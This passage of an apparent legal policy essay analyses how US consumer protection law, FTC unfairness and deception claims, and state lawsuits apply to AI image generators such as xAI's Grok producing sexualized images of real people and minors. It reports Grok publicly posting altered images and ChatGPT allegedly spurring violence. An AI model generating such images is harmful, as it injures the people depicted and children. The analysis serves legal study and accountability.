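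xAI had told the court that in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The office cited these figures against xAI as proof that existing laws, which mostly punish people for spreading images, weren't stopping the large volume of abusive images. In a suit under Section 5, the same figures would help show that abuse was a predictable consequence of offering the feature.

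The office overstated the law when it cited *Casillas* to list nonconsensual sexual images among the kinds of speech with no constitutional protection. As Techdirt notes, the court in *Casillas* accepted that the images were protected speech and upheld the statute because the legislature had written it narrowly enough. Minnesota's newer law would have to pass the same test.

The office's argument about authorship also carries a risk. It quoted xAI's description of Grok's output as "images and videos that users create" and concluded that xAI had no speech of its own to defend. But if users create the images, xAI has a better claim to Section 230 immunity. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories in xAI's suit, so the court may not have to resolve this conflict soon. A state could avoid the conflict by arguing that the model creates the image but nobody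 at the company expresses anything through it.

### What the courts have decided so far

On July 31, federal judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI "nudification" law before it took effect. He noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it to ask for emergency relief. Grok had already changed in Minnesota by the time he ruled again in September, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

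On September 4, Frank denied a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law while the case continued. xAI had to show, among other things, that without the injunction it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Frank held that it had not shown this, and that its delay suggested there was no such harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

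The judge did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, or whether xAI was likely to win on that question. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case. The ruling is therefore not a finding that states can ban nudification tools, or that generated images aren't speech.

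Frank refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, but on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, suspended it. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) describes a one-sentence order without reasons. Courts normally consider an appeal's chance of success before granting such a request, so the judges may have doubts about the law. They evidently didn't consider xAI's delay a reason to refuse, although in February the same court had held a 16-month delay against a legislator challenging Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

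The appeal could affect Section 5 cases through how the court treats fault. In *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) thinks it may settle what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company can be liable. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would otherwise stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. A company that owed $500,000 for every mistake would have a similar reason to block anything it was unsure about.

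Section 5(n) doesn't require knowledge or intent either, so the FTC could face the same objection. It would have better answers than Minnesota does, because it has to weigh the harm from over-blocking and would be challenging a practice rather than a single image. Following *Neovi*, it could also choose cases where the company knew about the problem and kept offering the product. Unlike a bookseller, who can't read every book in the shop, a company can run a classifier on every image before anyone sees it, although the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

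## The FTC's record and the state lawsuits

The public record shows only one FTC unfairness claim over what a generative model produced, a count against Rytr over generated reviews. The agency later set that case aside. It doesn't appear to have claimed unfairness over explicit images. States and cities have gone further, and Baltimore has pleaded unfairness against the companies behind Grok.

### The FTC's steps since 2023

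In a May 2023 blog post on the design of generative AI tools, the FTC's staff wrote that a practice can be unlawful "even if not all customers are harmed". This would help in a case about rare failures, because a company couldn't defend a generator merely by showing that it works properly for most people. The staff also advised companies against firing the people who work on AI ethics, since such cuts would make it harder to persuade the agency that they had taken risks seriously. But the post isn't binding, and the agency's leadership has since changed.

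On January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. The complaint concerned harm that My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, allegedly posed to young users. The FTC did not release the complaint with the announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it alleged unfairness, deception or both. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman within days, dissented, arguing that the complaint rested on a misreading of Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment.

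The FTC continued to examine chatbots after Ferguson's dissent. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information for a study under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cites media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking the risks to children, such as "indecent or obscene role-play scenarios". The agency wanted to know how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they approve characters, and what they tell users about the intended audience.

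The questions about testing resemble the FTC's allegations against Rite Aid, but the study is not an investigation of any company. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, wrote that it served no specific law enforcement purpose. He also wrote that chatbots are "products like any other", that their makers must obey consumer protection law, and that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later inquiries found violations. Meador's view is more favorable to enforcement than Ferguson's was in the Snap case, although Ferguson voted for the study.

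The FTC's recent AI cases have mostly concerned advertising. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs its Bureau of Consumer Protection, described several in a March 2026 speech, *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. The agency accused Air AI of falsely promising that its software could replace customer service staff and earn its buyers money. It accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate when the company's own tests showed 53.2% accuracy on non-academic writing. Mufarrige argued that stopping deception helps a new technology by encouraging people to adopt it.

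The current leadership still supports unfairness claims in general. Mufarrige praised a February 2026 settlement with Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits, in which two of the three counts alleged unfair practices. The agency's reluctance seems specific to AI, where it sees a greater risk of suppressing useful products.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, gives the FTC an easier way to act against some generated images. Platforms had a year to set up a removal process. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The duty covers generated images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from real ones.

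The Act treats a platform's failure to comply reasonably as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove any of the three parts of the unfairness test. It can also seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, even from a first offender, which it can't do in an ordinary Section 5 case.

This power has large gaps as a remedy for unsafe outputs. The duty begins only after publication, and the removal process doesn't require a company to stop its model from making another image. The duty applies mainly to platforms where people share their own content, so a generator that shows its images only to the user who prompted it is probably exempt. It covers X but may not cover Grok's separate app.

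The Act also defines an intimate image narrowly, as one that shows exposed genitals or a woman's exposed nipples, sexual conduct, or certain other explicit content. It generally doesn't cover pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, which made up much of Grok's output in early January 2026. It never covers pictures of invented people, so it doesn't help a user who types "car accident" and gets a picture of an invented person in lingerie. The FTC would still need Section 5 to address all these images.

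### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter what the FTC later called the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency responded in July 2026 with its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which both commissioners approved. The proposal relies entirely on the FTC's authority over deceptive practices.

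According to the reasoning set out in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), AI companies tell the public, through their marketing and the nature of the product, that their systems are meant to give accurate and objective answers. A company that deliberately designs a model to pursue some other goal without disclosing it therefore misleads users, even if the company is trying to comply with a state law. A disclosure protects the company only if it is prominent enough to change what users expect. Mistakes that result from the limits of the technology, such as invented facts, generally don't count as misleading users.

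Critics attacked the idea that a model has an accurate state that a company can steer it away from. The law firm ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century for *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026). All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King Jr., but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Neither list is the correct one, so a regulator would have no standard for deciding which company had steered its model. ZwillGen would prefer the FTC to keep asking whether companies can back up their specific claims.

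In their *Comments* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF drew a comparison with newspapers. Few people would call it consumer protection if an agency announced that readers expect the truth, and that any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a disclaimer. The groups also warned that future commissioners could use the same power against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccines. Techdirt complained that the FTC had not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejected the claim that a company deceives people by removing bias from its system.

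These are strong objections to any test that requires the FTC to identify the best answer. They are weaker in a case against a company whose internal documents show that it hid an objective from its customers, but the proposal isn't limited to such cases.

### Whether it could discourage safety filters

A company might worry that the FTC would treat a filter as steering, because a filter deliberately changes a model's output. According to ZwillGen, the proposal exempts measures that limit speech the First Amendment doesn't protect. That exemption would cover a block on obscenity or on sexual abuse images of real children, but it doesn't clearly cover an ordinary nudity filter, because most nudity is protected speech.

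Such a filter should usually be safe anyway. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the test as whether a company steers outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users". Someone who types "car accident" wants an image of a car accident, and a filter that removes an unrequested nude brings the result closer to that. If the service refuses a request for a lawful nude, the user knows it refused and isn't misled.

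A safeguard is riskier when the service doesn't tell users about it. Suppose an art student asks for a life drawing, and the service rewrites the prompt so that the figure is clothed. The student may think this is the best the model can do. A clear notice that the service doesn't produce nudity should solve the problem, as long as the company doesn't bury it in the terms of service.

The FTC's theory might also apply to explicit output that users didn't request. Suppose a company tunes its image generator to keep people using it, learns that the tuning also makes the generator depict women undressed, and tells nobody. The company has arguably pursued an undisclosed objective at the expense of what users asked for. It would reply that the nudity was a technical error, as when a chatbot makes up a fact, so the case would depend on what the company knew and why it kept the tuning.

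The proposal could still make companies more cautious about safeguards in general. Public Knowledge and the other groups argue that its vagueness would help officials informally pressure developers, who may prefer changing a product to fighting their regulator. That pressure is most likely over politically disputed answers. The current FTC seems very unlikely to object to a filter that keeps nudity away from children, since the agency has made protecting children online a priority.

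### How state statutes differ

A state's lawyers are bound by the wording of their own statute. Some legislatures banned unfair practices in general terms, much as Congress did, while others listed the forbidden practices. The table compares five states.

| State | What the statute forbids | Consequence for a case about unsafe outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Florida | Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices in general | The state can plead unfairness directly |
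| Illinois | Unfair or deceptive practices in general | Courts use the FTC's older factors, so public policy can count for more than under Section 5(n) |
| Maryland | "Unfair, abusive, or deceptive" practices, which "include" those on a list | The state can argue that the list isn't complete |
| Virginia | Listed practices, including a broad ban on deception and misrepresentation | With no general ban on unfairness, the state needs a listed practice, usually a misstatement |
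| Oregon | Listed practices and "unconscionable" tactics | Other unfair conduct is covered only if the attorney general has first banned it by rule |

Illinois's test for unfairness differs greatly from the federal one. In *Robinson v. Toyota Motor Credit* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court asked whether a practice offends public policy, whether it is immoral or oppressive, and whether it substantially injures consumers. A practice can be unfair without meeting all three criteria. An Illinois court could therefore give the laws against nonconsensual intimate images much more weight than a federal court could.

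### Baltimore's complaint

On March 24, 2026, Baltimore sued X, xAI and SpaceX under its own consumer protection ordinance, which borrows Maryland's definitions. Most of the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) concerns deception, but the city also alleges unfair practices "independently of deception".

On avoidability, the city alleges that people can't protect themselves "once Grok is in the marketplace", because Grok can generate harmful content about them "without notice or participation". This is the argument for treating the people depicted as injured consumers. The city also counts residents who only saw the images as injured. Grok posted its results publicly, so people could see them on X without using Grok.

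The city alleges that the companies offered image editing without adequate safeguards or meaningful age restrictions, promoted the "spicy" mode, and failed to use industry-standard protections. It also objects to their January decision to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers. The companies presented this as a restriction, but the city argues that it turned a widely abused feature into a paid one. This argument is plausible, although a paywall also reduces the number of people who can abuse a feature and makes them easier to identify.

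The most obvious weakness in the city's claim is that it doesn't address the benefits of Grok's image tools. The city alleges substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, which covers two parts of the federal test. It then relies on public policy, citing the FTC's 1980 statement without mentioning that Congress reduced the role of public policy in 1994. Maryland's legislature has told courts to give "due consideration and weight" to federal interpretations of Section 5, so xAI could argue that the claim is incomplete. The city could reply that Maryland never enacted Section 5(n). It could also fix the gap fairly easily, since blocking sexualized edits of real people would deprive users of very little.

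The city's stronger evidence of deception comes from statements that are clearly X's own. The company's published rules promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and its chief executive at the time, Linda Yaccarino, told the Senate in January 2024 that this could include computer-generated images. The city also relies on a web page that described sexualized deepfakes as strictly prohibited in the "spicy" mode, but the page was not on xAI's main website, so the city will have to prove that xAI was responsible for it.

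The city also cites an early January post in which Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards", and treats it as an admission by the companies. A chatbot's explanation of its own failure is poor evidence of what the company's employees knew, because the model may have just generated a plausible answer. But the city argues more broadly that whatever Grok posts is the companies' own content, and if so, they can't easily disown this post.

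The city estimates that between 175,000 and 180,000 residents had X accounts and were therefore exposed to the images or at risk of appearing in them. The figures it used give about 173,000, and it assumed that people in Baltimore use X at the national rate. Having an account also doesn't prove that someone saw the images. These weaknesses may not matter much, because Maryland's standard is much easier for a plaintiff to meet than Section 5(n), and a prohibited practice is a violation "whether or not any consumer in fact has been misled, deceived, or damaged".

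### Virginia and Oregon

In January 2026 a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about Grok. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they wanted xAI to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts. An effective opt-out would make the harm easier for X users to avoid, but it wouldn't protect someone whose photograph a stranger had copied from elsewhere.

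The announcement refers to laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material but doesn't mention consumer protection. Virginia and Oregon joined the letter, but they sued in November under their consumer protection statutes. Laws on intimate images mostly target the people who make or share the images, so a consumer protection statute was probably a more direct way to challenge the company's own decisions.

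In *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote a product that lagged behind its rivals. In published instructions, the companies told the model to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. By contrast, Jones says, most other major developers designed their products to be unable to produce sexualized images.

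A state with a general ban on unfairness could base its whole case on those design choices. Virginia instead claims that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. Jones argues in particular that X made false or misleading statements in January about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, because people could still make such images through the separate app and website. The design choices are still useful as evidence that the companies knew their assurances were untrue.

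This theory makes announcing a fix legally risky. If X had said nothing in January, Virginia would have had one fewer false statement to sue over, though people would have been no safer. A company can avoid this risk by describing the fix accurately, for instance by saying a new block works on X but not yet in the app.

Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, and the total will depend largely on how the court counts violations. If each false statement is one violation, the total might be tens of thousands of dollars. If each Virginian with an X account counts as one, it could approach $7 billion, assuming Virginians use X at the national rate. Both states also want the companies to give up the money they made from the alleged violations.

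In its reply, xAI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or generated, and said that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place in Grok. It said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police. xAI is mainly arguing that users were responsible. That argument has some relevance to an unfairness claim but is a weak answer to a deception claim, because a company's description of its own safeguards can be false even if users misused the tool.

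### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. Uthmeier had already been investigating the company and had widened the inquiry to possible crimes, as Rohrer (2026) reports in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. If Florida can prove that ChatGPT contributed to physical attacks, substantial injury will be much easier to show than it is for a plaintiff who relies on distress, but causation will be harder because a person chose to commit each attack.

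In September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida judges will therefore interpret the state's consumer protection statute. The ruling addressed which court should hear the case, not the merits of the claims.

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court for an injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails set by third parties and from offering ChatGPT to minors. He argued that the company can't regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. The part about minors fits consumer protection law fairly well, since children already use ChatGPT. The part about development is a stretch, because an unreleased model has not yet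 injured any consumers and Florida would need to show that it was likely to.

### The proposed class action in San José

Private individuals can't sue under Section 5, so people Grok depicted have to rely on other laws. Four of them have brought a proposed class action against xAI in the federal court in San José. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), three of the four allege that they posted ordinary photographs on X in the first days of January, found within a day or two that Grok had publicly posted altered versions, and reported the images to X. One of the three allegedly found at least six.

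The complaint does not allege that the fourth plaintiff is an X user. She learned in February that the police had arrested her father, and she alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X. Her situation shows the limits of a false advertising claim, because no promise X made to its users influenced anything she did.

So far, the parties have disputed where and how the case should proceed. X's terms of service direct users to sue in northern Texas, and xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to transfer the case there. It argued that the three X users had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms and kept using their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens, and that one plaintiff had joined in 2009 under terms that didn't bind him to later changes. Three other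 judges in the same district have enforced the Texas clause, so xAI has a reasonable chance of winning the transfer, at least against the X users.

xAI also asked Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. In the latest ruling that KQED reports, he refused to overturn an order that lets the plaintiffs use pseudonyms. The requests for a transfer and a pause were still pending. An attorney general who sues on behalf of a state avoids the first of these disputes, because the state never agreed to X's terms.

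### When to plead deception and when unfairness

Plaintiffs tend to lead with deception if the company has said anything specific about safety. A deception claim is easier to prove and avoids most of the defenses in the previous section. A company's statement about its own safeguards is its own content, so Section 230 gives it little protection. The First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial claims, though it does protect most nudity. Even the FTC's leaders prefer to describe their cases as being about deception. In his March 2026 speech, Mufarrige presented the action against Pornhub's owner as a case of deceiving users, although the agency had also pleaded unfairness.

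An unfairness claim is necessary when the company has been candid or silent, or when the injured person never relied on anything it said. If xAI had withdrawn every safety promise and openly advertised that Grok would undress anyone, Virginia's misstatement claim would lose most of its basis for the period after that change, and Baltimore's unfairness claim would become stronger. The change would not affect the position of the fourth plaintiff in San José.

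For unrequested explicit output, the choice between deception and unfairness depends mainly on how the company described its product. Microsoft rated Copilot Designer's Android app "E for Everyone" after Shane Jones had warned it about the images, so a state could start with deception. If a developer offered the same model with no age rating or safety claims, a state would have little basis for a claim except unfairness, and Virginia might have none.

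Plaintiffs have good reason to plead both unfairness and deception where a statute allows it. The FTC's unfairness count against D-Link failed, but the case continued on the surviving deception claims. Baltimore's unfairness claim could also fail, leaving the city to proceed on deception, if a judge decides that the city needed to address the benefits of Grok's image tools.

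## What an order on model outputs could require

If the FTC won or settled a case over an image generator, the order would need to specify what the company had to change. The Eleventh Circuit vacated the order against LabMD because it required "reasonably designed" security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to make a generator "reasonably safe" would have the same defect. The FTC's newer data security orders are a better model because they are far more detailed.

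### The Illuminate order

Illuminate Education sells software that schools use to keep student records. The FTC alleged that the company had promised to protect those records but stored them with poor security, and that a hacker accessed the data of 10.1 million students. Illuminate settled, and the FTC's *Decision and Order* of June 5, 2026, sets out what the company must do for the next ten years.

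The order forbids Illuminate from misrepresenting how well it protects student data or how soon it will tell schools about a breach. Within 90 days, the company must delete any data it doesn't need for its contracts, unless its customers want it kept, and publish a schedule for deleting the rest. During the public comment period, the privacy group EPIC asked for tighter limits on data, and EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) reports that the final order includes many of the group's recommendations.

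Most of the order concerns a written security program. A qualified employee must run the program and report to the board at least once a year, and within 30 days of any breach that the company has to disclose to a government body. Illuminate must assess its risks in writing every year and adopt safeguards that address them. Regardless of the assessment's results, it must also adopt certain safeguards, such as encrypting its databases of student data and requiring employees who use them to log in with a password and a second proof of identity other than a text message.

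Illuminate must scan its networks for weaknesses every four months and have testers try to break in once a year. An outside assessor reviews the program after the first 180 days and then every two years. An FTC official can reject the company's choice of assessor, and the assessor can't rely mainly on what managers say. The assessor must also report how many hours each team member worked.

Illuminate's chief information security officer must certify compliance every year. The company must send the FTC a report within 14 days of notifying any government body of a breach. FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company. If the government sues Illuminate for violating the order, the ten years generally start again.

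### How orders changed after 2018

The order against LabMD, which Tjoflat attached to his 2018 opinion, was similar in outline. It required a written program, a risk assessment and an outside review every two years, and it was to last twenty years. But it named no technical safeguards and only required LabMD to adopt "reasonable safeguards" against whatever risks the company found.

Andrew Smith, then director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the agency's response to the ruling in *New and Improved FTC Data Security Orders* (2020). He wrote that seven orders announced in 2019 added specific safeguards aimed at the failures in each complaint, and required assessors to provide more evidence and senior officers to certify compliance. One of the orders bound ClixSense, a small company that paid people to take surveys. According to Sunstein's *Twenty Years Under the Microscope*,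 its duties included changing default passwords and stopping employees from keeping unencrypted login details in their personal email.

Some defense lawyers called the revised orders "new but not improved" in the title of a 2020 article (Meal, Visser and colleagues), and some of the old vagueness remains. Illuminate must have "strong passwords", "properly configured" firewalls and "timely" repairs, and experts could argue over what each of those terms requires. Other parts of the order are much easier to enforce. If Illuminate let employees open a student database with only a password, a judge wouldn't need an expert to find a violation.

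### Clauses for an image generator

The table adapts the Illuminate order to a company that runs an image generator. The duties in the last column are hypothetical.

| Clause | Illuminate's duty | Possible duty for an image generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest claims | No misstatements about data protection | No misstatements about age suitability or how well filters work |
| Written program | Security program under a qualified employee | Output safety program covering the model, presets, prompt rewriting and filters |
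| Risk assessment | Yearly and after a breach | Yearly, before each new feature and after a serious incident, with separate findings for children and depicted persons |
| Named safeguards | Encryption, second proof of identity, limits on access | Filters on prompts and finished images; a block on sexualized edits of real people's photographs |
| Default settings | Employees see only the data they need | Adult mode off by default and unavailable on child accounts, which also get a stricter filter |
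| Testing | Scans every four months, a simulated break-in every year | A fixed set of harmless prompts, with a ceiling on the rate of explicit output |
| Changes | Review of the program after material changes | A new test whenever the model, a filter, a preset or the prompt rewriting changes |
| Outside assessment | Every two years | Every year, with extra prompts that the company hasn't seen |
| Certification | Yearly, by the chief information security officer | Yearly, by a senior executive, with the test results attached |
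| Incidents | Report to the FTC within 14 days of notifying another government body | A log of confirmed explicit outputs; a report within 14 days if one involves a child's account or a real person |
| Duration | Ten years | Ten years, with a review of the numerical limits every two |

The incident clause needs the most rewriting. Illuminate must report a breach when another law requires it to notify a government body. No general law requires a company to notify anyone when its generator shows a user a nude image the user didn't request, so the FTC would have to define a reportable incident itself. The log would also need an exception for sexual images of children, because keeping copies could be a crime. The company could record the prompt, the model version and the filter's score instead.

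The table omits the deletion clause because the closest equivalent would be an order to destroy the model, a much more drastic remedy. The testing clauses have some precedent in Rite Aid's settlement, which requires regular tests of any future biometric system.

The FTC shouldn't put every clause into every order. If its complaint concerned only children's accounts, it would have trouble justifying ten years of supervision over what adults see. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFPF Comment Re FTC Docket C 4316* (2026) accuses the agency of filling its consent orders with boilerplate that exceeds its legal authority. A company that agreed to such a clause would have little chance to challenge it later, but one that litigated could ask a court to strike it.

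### A vague clause and a measurable one

A clause modeled on LabMD's order might read:

> Respondent must maintain an output safety program reasonably designed to prevent its image generator from producing explicit images that users did not request.

Suppose the generator still sometimes returns a nude for "car accident", and the FTC argues that the company should have used a stricter filter setting. The company replies that a stricter setting would block thousands of swimwear and medical pictures. As in the dispute that Tjoflat imagined over LabMD's security, the clause would not help a judge decide who was right. The FTC would lose, because it must prove contempt of an injunction by clear and convincing evidence.

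A measurable clause might read:

> Before offering a new or changed version of its image generator to the public, Respondent must use that version, at its default settings, to make 100 images from each of the 2,000 Test Prompts. Respondent must not offer the version if more than 12 of the 200,000 images are Explicit Images, or if any one prompt produces more than two.

The order would attach the prompts and define the capitalized terms. A judge could then use the test results to decide whether the company had complied. The clause also prohibits the company from releasing a version that fails, whereas LabMD's order contained no prohibition.

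The limit of 12 corresponds to a ceiling of one explicit image in 10,000. A generator at that ceiling would produce an average of 20 explicit images in the test and have about a 4% chance of producing 12 or fewer. A generator with half that rate would pass about 79% of the time, and one with a quarter of that rate would almost always pass. To release updates on schedule, a company would therefore have to stay well below the ceiling.

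A test of only 1,000 images would be too small, because a generator that produced explicit images at ten times the ceiling rate would still have a 37% chance of producing none in the test.

The separate limit for each prompt catches failures that an average would hide. If "car accident" produced an explicit image 5% of the time and the other prompts never did, the generator could easily meet the overall limit but would have about an 88% chance of exceeding the limit of two explicit images for that prompt.

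This clause would be specific enough for the Eleventh Circuit, but the limit it sets could still be a bad one. The FTC would have to explain why it chose one in 10,000, perhaps by showing that a competitor already did better without refusing many more harmless prompts. On a service that makes 10 million images a day, that rate would allow 1,000 explicit images a day, and the company could say it had complied with the order. A company could also pass the test by refusing any prompt that mentioned a woman, so the test should record refusals as well.

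### Why outputs are harder to police than security

An inspector can check whether a company encrypts a database. But an image generator can return a harmless picture 99 times and a nude the hundredth time from the same prompt and settings. An inspector therefore can't prove whether a company is complying with a ceiling on the rate of unsafe images from one such image, or from an afternoon of testing that produces none.

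A company can also prepare for a fixed test. After Shane Jones's letters, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that had caused trouble, and a company under an order might likewise block the 2,000 test prompts but not similar ones. The assessor could keep some prompts secret, and FTC staff could try others while posing as users, as the Illuminate order allows. Secret prompts could be unfair, because the company could fail a test it had never seen. The order could reduce that problem by stating in advance how the assessor will choose them, for instance by sampling from users' ordinary prompts.

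A yearly test is inadequate because a company may change its model, its filters and the instructions behind its presets many times between tests, and any of those changes can alter how much nudity appears. Testing every change before release would solve this but could delay an urgent repair. A sensible exception would let the company tighten a filter immediately and run the test afterward.

People also disagree about what counts as explicit. Congress wrote the definition in the Take It Down Act, which is an advantage, but that definition leaves out underwear and swimwear. Minnesota's definition includes the inner thigh, so many holiday photographs would count as violations. An order could use the narrow definition for adults and a broader one for child accounts. It should also say who decides doubtful cases, for example a majority of three trained reviewers. If a classifier decided, the company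 could improve its results by choosing one that flags fewer images.

Finding qualified assessors would be difficult too. LabMD's order listed three recognized security credentials that an assessor could hold, and Illuminate's assessor must use procedures "generally accepted in the profession". No comparable credential exists for testing image generators for unwanted nudity, and the work is barely a profession yet. Academic researchers and AI evaluation companies could do it, but the first assessors would largely be inventing the standards they applied, and the company being assessed would be paying them.

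### Whether security orders have worked

The best-documented order is the FTC's against Twitter, which agreed in 2011 not to misrepresent its privacy and security practices. Twitter later asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target those users. The FTC treated this as a violation of the order, and in 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty and accept a new order.

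LifeLock and Facebook also paid to settle charges that they had violated earlier orders. LifeLock, which sold protection against identity theft, paid $100 million in 2015, in part for allegedly failing to maintain the security program that its 2010 order required. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order.

These cases show that an order doesn't guarantee compliance, but they can't show how often orders fail, because a company that quietly complies doesn't make the news. Twitter's new order does seem to have had some effect inside the company, although the evidence comes from the FTC, which wrote the order. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he directed employees to take actions that would have violated the order, according to an FTC finding quoted by Check My Ads, an advocacy group. Longtime security employees stepped in and added safeguards.

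Smith also cited research in support of the revised orders, including a study in which companies with a technology executive in top management were about 35% less likely to suffer a breach. The study looked at companies in general, not companies under FTC orders, and companies that promote such executives may already care more about security. A better test would compare breaches at companies under orders with breaches at similar companies that aren't.

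The costs are also in dispute. In May 2026 X Corp. (2026), as Twitter is now called, asked the FTC to set aside the 2022 order or end it that December. According to the FTC's (2026) summary of the petition, the company argues that the order costs it millions of dollars, duplicates other privacy laws, and punishes it for the conduct of people who have left. In *Letter to FTC on X Petition* (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), senators who oppose the request replied that X is Twitter's legal successor and that Musk knew what he was buying. Swift (2026) says other technology companies will probably ask for the same relief if X succeeds.

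X also claims that the previous administration pressured the platform over speech by using its power under the order to demand information. Whether or not that is true, the risk would be greater under an order about what a model may generate. An official with broad powers to question a company's output safety program could ask about the model's answers on abortion or immigration. A clause limited to listed prompts and a fixed definition of explicit images gives officials much less room to do so.

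### Why a first violation rarely costs money

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, as Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains. It can do so when the company also breaks certain statutes or FTC rules, but no rule covers unrequested explicit output. The agency can also penalize companies that knowingly repeat conduct it has condemned in a contested case, but it has never won such a case over generated images.

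For decades the FTC could also get money by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue an injunction, and asking the judge to order repayment too. In one such case, a court ordered Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business, to pay $1.27 billion for deceiving borrowers.

In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ended the FTC's practice of using Section 13(b) to obtain monetary relief. Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which the Court read as a remedy for future conduct. Congress had separately allowed courts to order compensation for consumers under Section 19, subject to conditions. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress would have written those conditions if the FTC could avoid them by suing under Section 13(b).

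Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the FTC can seek an injunction under Section 13(b) only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. If xAI had fully fixed Grok before the FTC sued, it could argue that there was no current or imminent violation to stop.

### The Section 19 route

To get money under Section 19 for an ordinary unfair practice, the FTC must first win a final order in its own administrative hearings. It must then sue in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* gives the deadline for this suit as three years after the violation. However, the statutory text in FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 57b* allows the suit until one year after the order becomes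 final if the agency began its administrative case within three years of the violation.

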